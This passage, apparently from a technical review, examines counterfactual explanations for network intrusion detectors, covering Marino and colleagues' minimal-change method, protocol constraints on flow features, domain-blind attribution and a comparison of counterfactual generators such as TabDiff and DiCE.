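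Every false alarm from this detector gives differences in the proportions 2, −1, −1, as long as $Q$ is the identity matrix and no feature's bound limits the change. Averaging a thousand of them changes only the length of the bars. The linear model of Marino and colleagues has three classes, but the same reasoning applies wherever only the boundary between normal and DoS limits the change. In that case, its chart of false alarms is close to a chart of the model's weights, and its chart of missed attacks should be roughly the same with the signs reversed, except where a feature has already reached its minimum or maximum. An engineer could learn most of this from the linear model without computing any modified records.

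The MLP's decision boundary can curve, so different errors can need different changes, and averaging those changes can be misleading. If half of the false alarms need duration raised by 0.4 and the other half need it lowered by 0.4, the average is zero and the chart shows no change in duration. A few severe errors can also dominate the average. If one record needs a change of 20 and 99 records need 0.1, the average is about 0.3, three times what the 99 records need. Plotting the spread of each feature would reveal both problems. Marino and colleagues compare original and modified values directly for duration, protocol and service, but give only averages for the other features.

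### The explanations

The explanations for normal traffic misclassified as DoS were similar for both models. Compared with the modified records, the originals had more connections to the same host, fewer successful logins and fewer operations performed as root (the administrator account). A larger share of connections came from the same source port, and a smaller share went to different services. The misclassified records all had a duration of zero, which the method increased. Marino and colleagues concluded that the classifier treats zero duration as suspicious.

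Marino and colleagues then repeated the analysis for the MLP, using rounding so that it could include categorical features. Most of the false alarms used a service labelled "private", one of 70 service labels in the dataset. The method changed the service in almost every record and the protocol in none. They inferred that the "private" service makes the model more likely to classify a record as an attack, and that the protocol is not relevant to the error.

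The second inference depends on how the categories were encoded, which is unreported. If each category is a number and the 70 services are about equally common, the standard deviation for service is about 20, so a move of 0.025 standard deviations is enough to round to a different service. With three protocols, most of them TCP, the standard deviation is nearer 0.45, and changing the protocol takes a move of about 1.1 standard deviations. The search would then change the service far more readily than the protocol, even if the model relied on both. Using a separate 0/1 column for each category would remove this particular imbalance.

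The DoS attacks classified as normal had lower error rates and more successful logins than their modified versions. Marino and colleagues concluded that misclassified records often have "conflicting characteristics between classes", such as an attack whose connections mostly succeed.

This fits the composition of the data. Tauscher and colleagues explain that DoS attacks often flood a host with incomplete connections, which produces high connection counts and high error rates. By their figures, 41,214 of the 45,927 DoS training records come from one such attack, neptune. A model trained on these records learns mainly to recognize neptune. It could easily miss a flood that completes its connections, and the minimal change would then make the record look more like neptune, with more errors and fewer logins.

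### How common are these features in normal traffic?

Every false alarm had zero duration. This helps to explain the errors only if the normal records that the model classified correctly had different durations, and Marino and colleagues do not show those records.

*block01 EDA*, an exploratory analysis of the 10% sample of KDD CUP 99, the parent dataset of NSL-KDD, reports a third quartile of 0 for duration, so at least three quarters of the sample's records have zero duration. This could be true even if no normal record had zero duration, because 391,458 of the 494,020 records are DoS attacks, according to *Fast Feature Reduction in intrusion detection datasets* (2013). *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* also explains that NSL-KDD contains only selected records of the parent data, so shares from one dataset can't be assumed to hold in the other.

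Of the first 100 records in a copy of NSL-KDD hosted on Hugging Face, 48 are normal and 52 are attacks.

| Feature | Normal records (of 48) | Attack records (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of 0 | 40 | 52 |
| No operations as root | 48 | 52 |
| No successful login | 17 | 50 |
| At least 100 recent connections to the same host | 5 | 35 |
| "Private" service | 1 | 23 |
| No recent connections to other services | 43 | 9 |

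Zero duration is also the usual value for normal traffic, at 83% of the normal records in the sample. The sample is small, so the true share might be anywhere from about 70% to 91%. The dataset stores duration in whole seconds, and all 26 normal web connections in the sample have a value of 0. Al Tobi and Duncan add in *KDD 1999 generation faults* that the parent data treats every ICMP packet (ICMP is the protocol behind ping) as a separate connection, which presumably produces more zeros.

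If the 2018 test set kept all 9,711 normal records, roughly 8,100 had zero duration. The MLP made about 745 test errors in total. Even if all of them were false alarms on zero-duration records, it would still have classified more than 90% of those records correctly. Zero duration may have contributed to the errors in combination with other features, but it does not distinguish the false alarms from most of the normal traffic that the model classified correctly.

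The change in duration may have another explanation. All eight records in the sample with a non-zero duration are normal, and some lasted for hours. A model trained on such data can learn that long connections are almost always harmless. The search can then correct a false alarm by lengthening the connection, even if a short duration is not a useful sign of an attack. The change may also be larger than it looks in standardised units. The standard deviation of duration in the sample is about 1,060 seconds, so an increase of 0.1 would add almost two minutes to a connection.

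The "private" service distinguishes attacks from normal traffic much better. It appears in 23 of the 52 attacks but only 1 of the 48 normal records, so a false alarm on a "private" connection differs from most normal traffic. A high connection count is also unusual in normal traffic. The five normal records with at least 100 recent connections to the same host are all domain name lookups, which computers make constantly to find the addresses of websites. These lookups also have zero duration and no login, so they fit the main points of the explanation. But most of the false alarms used the "private" service, so they were not domain name lookups, and the model probably classified most such lookups correctly.

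Other parts of the explanation have weaker support. None of the 100 records contains an operation performed as root, so a low number of root operations cannot distinguish errors from correct outputs here. Marino and colleagues also concluded that the classifier treats a low share of connections to different services as a sign of an attack, but in the sample a share of zero is typical of normal traffic and rare among attacks. They could still be right about the classifier, because a model with correlated features can give one of them a weight that contradicts the overall pattern in the data. In that case, the model would have learned something strange that deserves an engineer's attention, but it would not match expert knowledge.

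### Groups within the errors

Normal traffic also varies. Wilkinson and Thomson (2025), in *What Does Normal Even Mean?*, ran two clustering methods, which group similar records without using labels, on the benign records of NSL-KDD. One found three groups and the other 75, many of them tiny. Agreement between the two groupings was 0.68 by one measure and 0.57 by another, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no agreement.

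An average over all false alarms may therefore mix web traffic, name lookups and file transfers that the model misclassified for different reasons. It is unclear whether this happened in 2018. The "private" service predominated, which suggests that many of the false alarms were alike, in which case the average might describe them fairly well. Clustering the differences $x_0 - \hat{x}$ before averaging would have shown whether the average mixed different kinds of error.

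Two methods found the benign groups, which suggests that the groups are real. Wilkinson and Thomson also trained random forests with these groups as separate classes, expecting better results, but accuracy on NSL-KDD stayed at 72.1%.

### The t-SNE plot

Marino and colleagues also plotted the records the MLP misclassified, along with their modified versions, using t-SNE, a technique that shows records with many features as points on a plane and keeps similar records close together where possible. The modified records appeared almost exactly on top of the originals, which the researchers took as evidence that the method finds the minimum modifications needed.

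The plot supports a weaker claim, that the changes are small compared with the differences between misclassified records. It cannot show that the changes are minimal, because a modified record's point might still cover the original's if the change were twice as large as necessary. Distances on the plot are also a poor guide to distances between records, since t-SNE spreads out dense regions and compresses sparse ones. Because the plot contains only misclassified records and their modified versions, it does not show whether the changes moved the records closer to correctly classified ones.

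Wilkinson and Thomson, who use t-SNE on the same dataset, point out that interpreting its patterns is entirely up to the user, so they coloured their plots with the results of the two clustering methods as a check. For the 2018 experiment, Marino and colleagues do not report the average length of the change or the share of errors for which the search reached the true class, though both numbers would have been more informative than the plot.

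### The match with expert knowledge

Marino and colleagues themselves judged that the explanations match expert knowledge. They did not ask security analysts to rate the explanations or use them to diagnose errors, and they did not compare the method with LIME or SHAP, which already existed. Many connections, short durations and few logins are consistent with a flood, whether the method found the causes of these particular errors or only the general features that the classifiers associate with DoS. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart for the linear model.

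Marino and colleagues could have listed the features on which the false alarms differ most from correctly classified normal records. This simple comparison would have helped show whether the minimal changes add anything to that list. The "private" service would probably be near the top of both. The experiment used only NSL-KDD. Anyone repeating it on newer traffic will have to choose the network size and search settings that Marino and colleagues do not report.

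## Keeping the modified record possible as network traffic

Marino and colleagues bound each feature of a modified record separately, but many features come from the same packets, and others depend on the protocol. A search that only stays within the bounds can therefore correct an error with a record that no traffic could produce.

### Features that move together

CICFlowMeter is a program that turns captured packets into flow records. *NetDiffuser* (2026), a paper on generating deceptive traffic, points out that the program calculates the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the gaps between packets from the same list of gaps. If the monitoring script's six packets are 1 millisecond apart and someone edits the script to wait three seconds before sending the last one, all three values rise.

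| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.005 s | 3.005 s |
| Packets per second | 1,200 | 2 |
| Mean gap | 1 ms | 601 ms |
| Longest gap | 1 ms | 3,001 ms |
| Standard deviation of gaps | 0 ms | 1,342 ms |

A minimal change might raise the duration to three seconds and leave the other features unchanged. At 1,200 packets per second, the connection would then contain about 3,600 packets, but the packet count in its record would still be six.

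NSL-KDD has similar dependencies. Its error rate for a host is the share of recent connections that failed, so if the connection count is 2, the rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A search that lowers the count to 2 and the rate to 0.3 keeps both values within their bounds but creates a record that no real traffic could produce. Some features also depend on the protocol. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) gives the example of TCP flags, which only TCP flows can have. These markers in a packet's header open, acknowledge or close a connection.

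El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, sort such rules into four families.

| Kind of rule | Example | A record that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted values | Exactly one protocol column equals 1 | 0.5 for TCP and 0.5 for UDP |
| Order | Longest packet ≥ mean ≥ shortest | A mean of 300 bytes and a maximum of 200 |
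| Protocol | TCP flags are zero unless the protocol is TCP | A UDP flow with a SYN flag |
| Derived quantities | Range = longest − shortest | Lengths from 100 to 500 bytes, with a range of 250 |

People can write these rules from knowledge of the protocols or learn them from data. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) learns them for features that depend on a "primary" feature such as the protocol, and permits a combination if at least one training record contains it. This is easy to automate, but it forbids combinations that the protocols allow and the training data happens to lack. This is a drawback when explaining false alarms, because a misclassified benign record may well be unusual, and so may the possible records closest to it.

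Rules written by hand can be too loose. One of the order rules that El-Mahmoud and colleagues use limits the standard deviation of packet lengths to their range. A record with lengths from 0 to 100 bytes and a standard deviation of 90 passes, although no set of packets has these values. (With two packets, the sample standard deviation can reach about 71, and with more packets the limit is lower.)

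### Three levels of realism

El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish three standards that a record can meet. A record belongs to the rule-valid set if it satisfies every rule on a fixed list. It is support-consistent if it resembles observed data, meaning that its plausibility score, computed against a named sample, exceeds a chosen threshold. It is reconstructable if some valid packet trace would produce exactly that record after software extracted and scaled the trace's features.

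None of these standards guarantees another. The record with the standard deviation of 90 obeys the rules, but nobody could reconstruct it as packets. A UDP record with a single stray SYN flag might closely resemble thousands of real records and still break a rule. A script that opens 400 connections of exactly 17 seconds produces real traffic, even if nothing like it appears in the data. If the rules were correct and complete, every reconstructable record would obey them, but a practical list of rules is rarely complete. El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested only the first standard.

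### From features back to packets

The numbers that a model receives make up its feature space, and the real packets belong to the problem space. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes a function $\varphi$ that maps a real object $z$ to its features, $\varphi(z) = x$. In general, $\varphi$ has no inverse and no gradient. The paper's experiments were on Android malware, but this difficulty also affects flow records.

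Suppose a program sends two packets, of 100 and 300 bytes. The record contains a total of 400, a mean of 200, a minimum of 100 and a maximum of 300. Sending the larger packet first gives the same four values, so the record doesn't determine the packets. If a search raises the mean to 210 without changing the other values, no packets fit the record. Gradients can't be used to get from the record to the packets either, because packets come in whole numbers, so the features have no derivative with respect to the number of packets.

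The remaining option is to edit the traffic and see which features result. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended changes side-effect features. If the three-second wait is meant to raise the duration, the lower packet rate and longer gaps are its side effects. These values also go into the model and can change its output. A detector might associate long gaps with slow attacks, which hold connections open to exhaust a server. The edited script could then still set off the alarm, even though the search on the features had predicted that a longer duration would prevent it. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on attacks against industrial detectors, the framework of Pierazzi and colleagues explains why success rates measured on features alone are systematically higher than those achievable with real objects.

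Pierazzi and colleagues ask designers of such an attack to specify which edits are available, what the altered object must still do, whether it would look genuine to a person, and whether it would survive preprocessing such as filtering. Most of this carries over to explanations. The modified version of a false alarm should still be harmless traffic, preferably doing the same job. If the server no longer replied in the script's modified record, the connection would not have worked as a check of the server. The modified version of a missed attack should still be the same attack, but the model should catch it.

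Attackers can also change only some of a flow's features, a restriction that explanations do not need. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) counts 42 of 82 flow features as controllable by an attacker and never modifies the rest, which include the protocol, the TCP flag counts and all statistics on the server's replies. An explanation can reasonably name any of these. If a detector raised a false alarm because the server's reply was unusually short, a search that held the reply fixed would miss the reason. Even the controllable features cannot always change independently. The 42 include the forward packets per second, which is determined by two others, the duration and the number of forward packets (those from the side that opened the connection).

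*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) adds a middle category for statistics that a sender can influence only by repeating behaviour across flows. The script's count is one of these statistics, so an explanation based on lowering it concerns the script's other connections as well as the one that set off the alarm.

### An impossible record in print

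Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, generated counterfactuals for records that a neural network had classified as attacks. They list five counterfactuals for one record from CIC-DDoS-2019, a dataset of denial-of-service traffic. Two of them, numbered 3 and 4, have 77,926 bytes in a single packet of length 0.

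| Feature | Original | Counterfactual 3 | Counterfactual 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 17 (UDP) | 17 (UDP) | 0 |
| Forward packets | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Backward packets | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest forward packet (bytes) | 581 | 0 | 0 |
| Longest forward packet (bytes) | 581 | 0 | 0 |
| Total forward length (bytes) | 1,162 | 77,926 | 77,926 |
| Standard deviation of forward lengths | 0 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
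| Duration (microseconds) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Packets per second | 666,668 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Bytes per second | 387,333,669 | 0 | 0 |
| TCP flags | none | PSH, RST, ACK, CWE | PSH, SYN, CWE |
| Model's output | attack | attack | benign |

The original record is consistent. Two packets of 581 bytes make 1,162 bytes, and the rates match a duration of 3 microseconds, apart from small rounding errors.

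Both counterfactuals break the order rule, because one packet with a total of 77,926 bytes has a mean length of 77,926, above the maximum of 0. Raising the maximum would not help, since an ordinary IP packet holds at most 65,535 bytes. The standard deviation should be 0, because there is only one packet. The rates break the rules for derived quantities. One packet in a microsecond is a million packets per second, whereas a rate of 0.042 would need a connection of about 24 seconds. Similarly, 77,926 bytes in a microsecond cannot give 0 bytes per second.

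The counterfactuals also break the protocol rule. Counterfactual 3 is UDP but has four kinds of TCP flag and a TCP window size of 65,535. Counterfactual 4 has three kinds of flag and a protocol number of 0 (TCP is 6). The other three examples don't have the 77,926 bytes, but they have the same impossible packet rate, and each has at least one TCP flag even though its protocol isn't TCP. One has six PSH flags but only one packet.

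Per-feature bounds would probably not have caught the impossible lengths and rates. For their method, Galwaduge and Samarabandu scaled the numerical features with a quantile transform, which replaces each value with its rank in the data. Standard software reverses this transform by looking up the value at a given rank, so it can return only values within the observed range. The 0.042 in all five examples may be the lowest packet rate in the data.

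Two of the five examples, including counterfactual 3, also fail the most basic requirement, since the model still classifies them as attacks. Counterfactual 4 reaches the benign class, but with fewer packets and 67 times as many bytes, a combination the connection could not have had, so an analyst can learn little about the traffic from it.

Galwaduge and Samarabandu measured plausibility with the local outlier factor, which compares how densely data surrounds a record with how densely it surrounds the record's neighbours. Their methods scored well on this dataset on average. The scores of these five records are unknown, but the measure only checks whether a record resembles other data. It does not require a total to agree with a maximum.

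### Explanations that depend on impossible records

Impossible records also affect explanations even when the analyst never sees them. LIME and SHAP run the model on many altered versions of a record, and some of these versions could not occur as network traffic. The training data contained nothing like them, so the model's outputs on them can be arbitrary, yet these outputs influence the feature scores. El-Mahmoud and colleagues call this domain blindness.

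Two detectors could give the same output for every rule-valid record and differ only on UDP flows with TCP flags. No real traffic could reveal the difference. LIME might still explain the same alert differently for each detector if the altered records it generates include such flows.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if an explanation method queries only rule-valid records. Suppose two models respond identically to every rule-valid record, and a run of the method on the first model queries only such records. Then a run on the second model with the same starting record and random choices gives the same explanation. Both runs make the same first query. Because that query is valid, the models give the same response, which leads to the same second query, and so on until both runs stop. The theorem applies only to methods that learn about the model solely through these queries.

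To "respond identically", two functions must match in everything the method uses, so equal outputs are not enough if it uses gradients. El-Mahmoud and colleagues give the example of two features, $u$ and $v$, with a rule that $v$ must be 0. The functions $f(u,v) = 0$ and $g(u,v) = v$ agree on every valid record, but their gradients there are $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so a method that uses gradients would distinguish them even without querying an invalid record.

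The study concerns feature attribution, so applying it to minimal changes is an inference. The proof seems to carry over, because a search for a modified record is also a series of queries followed by a result. But the method of Marino and colleagues would not meet the proof's conditions, because its search computes gradients on records with fractional flags, such as the script's login value of 0.09. The search could therefore find different minimal changes for two detectors that treat all real traffic identically. Even a search that met the conditions would be protected only against records that the declared rules exclude, and the theorem does not guarantee a good explanation.

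### What changed when LIME followed the rules

El-Mahmoud and colleagues built protocol-aware versions of LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (a method that compares a network's internal activations on an input with those on a reference input). They tested these versions on four datasets with a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost (a boosted tree ensemble). For each altered record, their version of LIME draws a protocol from the training data, then draws the other discrete features from training records with that protocol. It adds random noise to the continuous features and corrects any values that break the rules before querying the model.

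They measured repeatability by running LIME several times on the same record and comparing the lists of top features. A score of 1 means the lists are identical, and 0 means they have no features in common. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Dataset | Standard LIME | Protocol-aware LIME |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
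| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

With the rules, mean stability fell from 1.0 to 0.575 in the six settings where standard LIME was perfectly repeatable. It rose from 0.31 to 0.58 in the other six, so the rules did not make LIME less stable in general. The perfect scores depended on how standard LIME chose its altered records and were not a sign of reliability.

The experiment changed the rules and the sampling at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. Protocol-aware LIME may compare a UDP record with altered versions that use TCP, which could itself add variation.

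The other results are mixed. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also replaced top-ranked features with their average values and checked whether a feature's score correlated with its effect on the output. For LIME, this correlation changed sign in five of the 12 settings, including all four with the neural network, where its mean fell from 0.28 to −0.07. But replacing features with averages can break the rules, so the test is hard to interpret. After an attack and a repair, the protocol-aware versions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients gave attributions closer to the original ones than the standard versions did. Their average cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction, were 0.45 and 0.41, compared with −0.02 and 0.21. For SHAP and LIME, the protocol-aware versions did worse.

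With the protocol-aware versions, the average rank correlation between methods rose from 0.22 to 0.37, partly because two of the versions share a reference record. Their rankings also helped shrink models. Using the Integrated Gradients ranking, the researchers removed 90.5% of the input features for a median loss of 0.89 percentage points in weighted F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The protocol-aware versions are slower, however. Explaining one output of the neural network with LIME took 1.7 seconds instead of 0.09.

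### Discarding or repairing impossible records

The simplest way to enforce the rules is to ignore them during the search, then discard any result that breaks one. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, did this with seven attacks on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD. Up to 80.3% of the altered records were invalid, depending on the attack. FGSM and PGD were poorly suited to the task because they change every feature. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for small changes, produced the lowest share of invalid records. This is mildly encouraging for Marino and colleagues' method, which has a similar objective.

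The 80.3% depends heavily on the filter, which checks that flags are 0 or 1, that a record has one protocol, and that its service and connection status are possible for TCP. It does not check relations between continuous features, such as an error rate and a count, so some records that passed may be impossible. The filter may also reject too many records. In the paper's text, it rounds binary values, but the published algorithm casts them to integers, which in many programming languages turns 0.95 into 0. A tiny decrease in the TCP column would then make a record invalid.

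Discarding a modified record that fails the filter leaves the analyst without an explanation. Repair corrects the record instead. El-Mahmoud and colleagues use a repair routine that restores permitted values and the order of statistics, limits the standard deviation, sets TCP-only fields to zero for other protocols, and recomputes derived quantities.

They applied it to attacks on their neural network that could shift each feature by up to a tenth of its range. FGSM caused errors on 63.7% of correctly classified records before repair and 51.5% after. For PGD, the share fell from 74.6% to 58.8%. The attacks were therefore still about four fifths as successful after repair. Grini and colleagues report a much larger effect from their filter, which reduced the severity of most attacks by between 52% and 99.8%. Part of the difference is probably that their filter discards records, whereas a repaired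 record can still be misclassified.

Minimal changes would probably lose their effect after repair more often than these attacks did. FGSM shifts a record by a fixed amount and can move it well past the decision boundary, whereas a minimal change only just crosses it. For the script, rounding the login flag from 0.09 to 0 brought the alert back. Anyone who repairs a modified record therefore needs to run it through the model again.

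The choice of repair also affects the explanation. In the published example, one could set the total of 77,926 bytes to 0 to match the packet lengths, or keep the total and add at least one more packet with suitable lengths. The first repair produces a record of an empty packet, and the second a record of a large transfer. Neither is necessarily the valid record nearest to the original, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their routine does not look for the nearest one.

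### Searching only among possible records

The alternative is to apply the rules during the search. Suppose a detector raises an alert when a connection's total traffic $t$ exceeds 4 kilobytes, so that $f = t - 4$. A benign connection sends $a = 1$ kilobyte and receives $b = 5$, so $t = 6$ and the detector raises a false alarm. Without rules, the minimal change lowers $t$ to 4 and leaves $a$ and $b$ alone, even though $a + b$ is still 6. Repairing the record then resets $t$ to 6, which undoes the change.

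A constrained search moves only $a$ and $b$ and derives $t$ from them. If $v$ is the change in these free features, then the change in the whole record is $r = Mv$, where

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The closed form for linear detectors still applies, with $M^T Q M$ in place of $Q$ and $M^T w$ in place of $w$:

$$v = -\frac{f(x_0)}{w^T M (M^T Q M)^{-1} M^T w}\,(M^T Q M)^{-1} M^T w.$$

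With $w = (0, 0, 1)$ and $Q$ as the identity, this gives $v = (-1, -1)$. The connection now sends nothing and receives 4 kilobytes, for a total of 4. The change has length 2.45 instead of 2 because the rule excludes the shorter change.

The distance here counts each byte twice, once in the total for its direction and once in the overall total. The problem is worse with CICFlowMeter's features, because one delay changes the duration, the packet rate and several statistics on gaps, and the distance includes all of these changes. A search would then avoid delays merely because CICFlowMeter computes many features from them. Giving derived features a weight of zero in $Q$ prevents this, and the rules still keep their values consistent.

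Rates and standard deviations are not linear, so they need an iterative search. *FENCE* (2019), an attack on neural networks in constrained settings, picks the feature with the largest gradient at each step. If that feature belongs to a group of dependent features, FENCE changes a representative feature, such as the number of connections, and recomputes the rest, including minimums, maximums and averages. For rules that depend on the protocol, one could run a separate search for each protocol, as Wachter and colleagues did for each value of race.

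With this approach, the problem that Marino and colleagues solve would also require $\hat{x}$ to lie in the rule-valid set. El-Mahmoud and colleagues write down a similar problem for attacks but leave it to future work, so their results do not show how much longer the changes would become or how often the search would fail.

An engineer inspecting the detector may still want a change that is impossible in real traffic. In the example, the change that lowers only $t$ is more informative because it correctly identifies the one feature the detector uses, whereas the constrained change spreads over all three. An analyst who asks what the connection would have had to do differently needs the constrained change.

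A record that satisfies the rules may still not correspond to any packets. If an organisation controls the traffic that caused a false alarm, it can test this by adding the three-second wait to the script, capturing the new packets and passing their flow record to the detector.

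## Other ways to search for a counterfactual record

Marino and colleagues start from a misclassified record and follow gradients to the decision boundary. Other methods look for several records at once, move between connections in the dataset, or generate new records with a model of the traffic. In 2025, Galwaduge and Samarabandu compared eight methods on three intrusion datasets. Guided diffusion nearly always reached the benign class, while the method closest to Marino and colleagues' 2018 method almost never did. That failure may be due more to software settings than to gradient search itself.

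### Gradient search and diverse sets

*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python library that collects counterfactual methods under one interface. The library's version of Wachter and colleagues' gradient search uses the L1 distance, cannot hold a chosen feature fixed, and handles categorical features only if they have two values.

DiCE searches for several counterfactuals together. Its objective favours records that reach the desired class, stay close to the original and differ from one another. DiCE measures how much the records differ with the determinant of a matrix whose entry for records $i$ and $j$ is $1/(1+d_{ij})$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. With two records the determinant is $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$, which is 0 for identical records and approaches 1 as they move apart.

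For the monitoring script and the three-feature linear detector, either lowering count by 1 or raising duration by 2 corrects the false alarm. The L1 distance between the two modified records is 3, so the determinant is 0.94. An analyst who sees both records learns that either change is enough, which they could not learn from a single minimal change.

### Paths through data and searches among codes

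FACE returns only records that exist in the data. It builds a graph that links each record either to all records within a set distance or to its nearest neighbours. A shortest-path algorithm then searches for a route from the original to a record that has the desired class and lies in a dense region. The script's record, with a count of 60, might link to one with 52, then one with 41, then one with 30 that the detector classifies as benign. A benign record that is close but cut off by a gap in the data doesn't qualify. Building the graph takes a lot of computation, since comparing every pair in a dataset of 257,499 records means calculating about 33 billion distances.

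Autoencoders avoid the graph. An encoder compresses a record into a code $z$, a short list of numbers, and a decoder $g$ turns codes back into records. Because both learn from real traffic, decoded records tend to resemble it. The search changes the code instead of the record:

$$\min_{\delta} \; c(x, \hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{x} = g(z+\delta), \quad f(\hat{x}) > \theta,$$

where $c$ is a distance, $f$ the probability of the desired class and $\theta$ a threshold. If long connections in the training data have long gaps between packets, one change to the code can lengthen both. This makes consistent records more likely but, unlike an explicit rule, does not guarantee them. CCHVAE works this way, trying random codes at growing distances from the original's code until a decoded record has the desired class.

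VCNet generates counterfactuals without a search. Its decoder takes a code and a class label, and is trained together with the classifier that supplies the label. To produce a counterfactual, VCNet encodes the record, replaces the label with the desired one and decodes, which takes a few microseconds. The joint training is a drawback for explaining a detector already in service, because VCNet would normally come with its own classifier.

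### Guided diffusion

A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise to data. SCD, an earlier method for tables, converts all features into one continuous representation before adding noise. Galwaduge and Samarabandu propose TabDiff, which treats numbers and categories separately. After $t$ steps, a numerical feature $x_0$ has become

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon,$$

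where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the steps go on. At $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.4$, a scaled count of 1.0 becomes 0.63 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.77. A category with $K$ possible values keeps its value with probability $\bar{\alpha}_t + (1-\bar{\alpha}_t)/K$ and otherwise switches to one of the others at random. With three protocols, a TCP record would still be TCP with probability 0.6, and UDP and ICMP would each have probability 0.2.

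To explain an alert, TabDiff adds noise to the record and then removes it step by step with a trained network. Left alone, this would produce some realistic record of either class. A classifier therefore guides each step. Training this classifier on the diffusion model's outputs prepares it for the records it will meet. The guidance follows the gradient of a loss,

$$L = -\big[y \log f(x_t) + (1-y)\log(1-f(x_t))\big] + \lVert x_t - x_{\text{orig}} \rVert_1, \qquad x_t \leftarrow x_t - s\,\nabla L,$$

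where $y$ is the desired class (0 for benign), $f$ the attack probability and $s$ the strength of the guidance. As in the 2018 objective, the two terms pull in opposite directions. (The formula in the paper has a misplaced bracket and no minus sign, so minimising it would push the record towards the wrong class. The software presumably uses the standard form given here.) Repeating the process with fresh noise gives a different counterfactual each time.

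The full model needs 2,500 denoising steps, so Galwaduge and Samarabandu reduce the number by progressive distillation. A student network learns to do in one step what its teacher does in two, then becomes the teacher for the next student. Both networks predict $v = \cos(\phi)\,\epsilon - \sin(\phi)\,x$, because distillation works better with this target. It mixes the noise $\epsilon$ and the clean record $x$ using an angle $\phi$ that depends on the noise level. The final student takes 250 steps. Halving alone would give 1,250, 625 and then about 312 steps, so at least one round must have used another ratio.

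### The comparison on three datasets

Galwaduge and Samarabandu trained neural networks to separate benign traffic from attacks and drew 1,000 attack records from each test set. They took gradient search, DiCE, FACE and CCHVAE from the CARLA library and wrote their own versions of VCNet and SCD. All results are averages over five runs.

Validity here is the share of attack records for which a method found at least one counterfactual that the model classifies as benign. Sparsity is the number of features that differ between the counterfactual and the original record, so lower is better.

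| Method | UNSW-NB15 (34 features): validity | Features changed | CIC-DDoS-2019 (32 features): validity | Features changed | CIC-IDS2017 (49 features): validity | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.3 | 0 | 32.9 |
| DiCE | 0.99 | 33.2 | 0.04 | 3.8 | 1.00 | 3.6 |
| FACE | 0 | 1.0 | – | – | – | – |
| CCHVAE | 0 | 20.1 | – | – | – | – |
| VCNet | 0.97 | 34.0 | 0.97 | 20.2 | 0.93 | 30.0 |
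| SCD | 0.80 | 22.6 | 1.00 | 21.0 | 1.00 | 38.4 |
| TabDiff | 1.00 | 19.5 | 1.00 | 22.6 | 1.00 | 34.1 |
| TabDiff, distilled | 1.00 | 17.9 | 0.99 | 16.3 | 1.00 | 30.7 |

FACE and CCHVAE were too slow for the last two datasets. On UNSW-NB15, FACE took 396 seconds and distilled TabDiff 0.92.

Changing few features is useful only if the changes also alter the predicted class. Gradient search changed few features on two datasets, but the class stayed the same, so the changes don't explain the prediction. DiCE did very well on CIC-IDS2017, changing fewer than four features per record, although it took 36 seconds. On UNSW-NB15, it changed nearly every feature.

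The study measures plausibility as the logarithm of the local outlier factor, where 0 means that a record lies in a region as dense as its neighbours' regions. DiCE scored 6.82 on UNSW-NB15, so its records lay in regions about 900 times sparser than their neighbours' regions, if the logarithm is natural. On CIC-IDS2017 it scored 0.15. Galwaduge and Samarabandu attribute this inconsistency to random perturbations, but Pawelczyk and colleagues describe DiCE in their library as using gradient descent, so it is unclear which kind of search produced these results.

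The diffusion methods were the most dependable, but they changed 18 of 34 features, which is hardly minimal. The real number may be lower, because a count that treats any difference as a change would include rounding errors. In the published example, a packet length of 581 bytes became 580.999972 after it was scaled and converted back.

The validity scores also favour methods that produce several counterfactuals, since only one has to be valid. The next table shows how many of ten TabDiff counterfactuals were valid, along with the other effects of distillation.

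| | UNSW-NB15 | CIC-DDoS-2019 | CIC-IDS2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid counterfactuals out of ten | 7.4 → 5.0 | 8.9 → 3.9 | 7.5 → 7.7 |
| Log of the outlier factor | 0.12 → 0.68 | 0.12 → 0.15 | 0.19 → 0.53 |
| Seconds | 6.22 → 0.92 | 15.55 → 1.65 | 6.83 → 0.54 |

On CIC-DDoS-2019, a single counterfactual from the distilled model was valid only 39% of the time. If ten attempts succeed independently at that rate, at least one succeeds in 99% of cases, which matches the reported validity. The low rate for single attempts matters little in practice, because software can run each counterfactual through the detector and discard the failures. But the comparison with gradient search and VCNet is uneven, because they had only one attempt per record.

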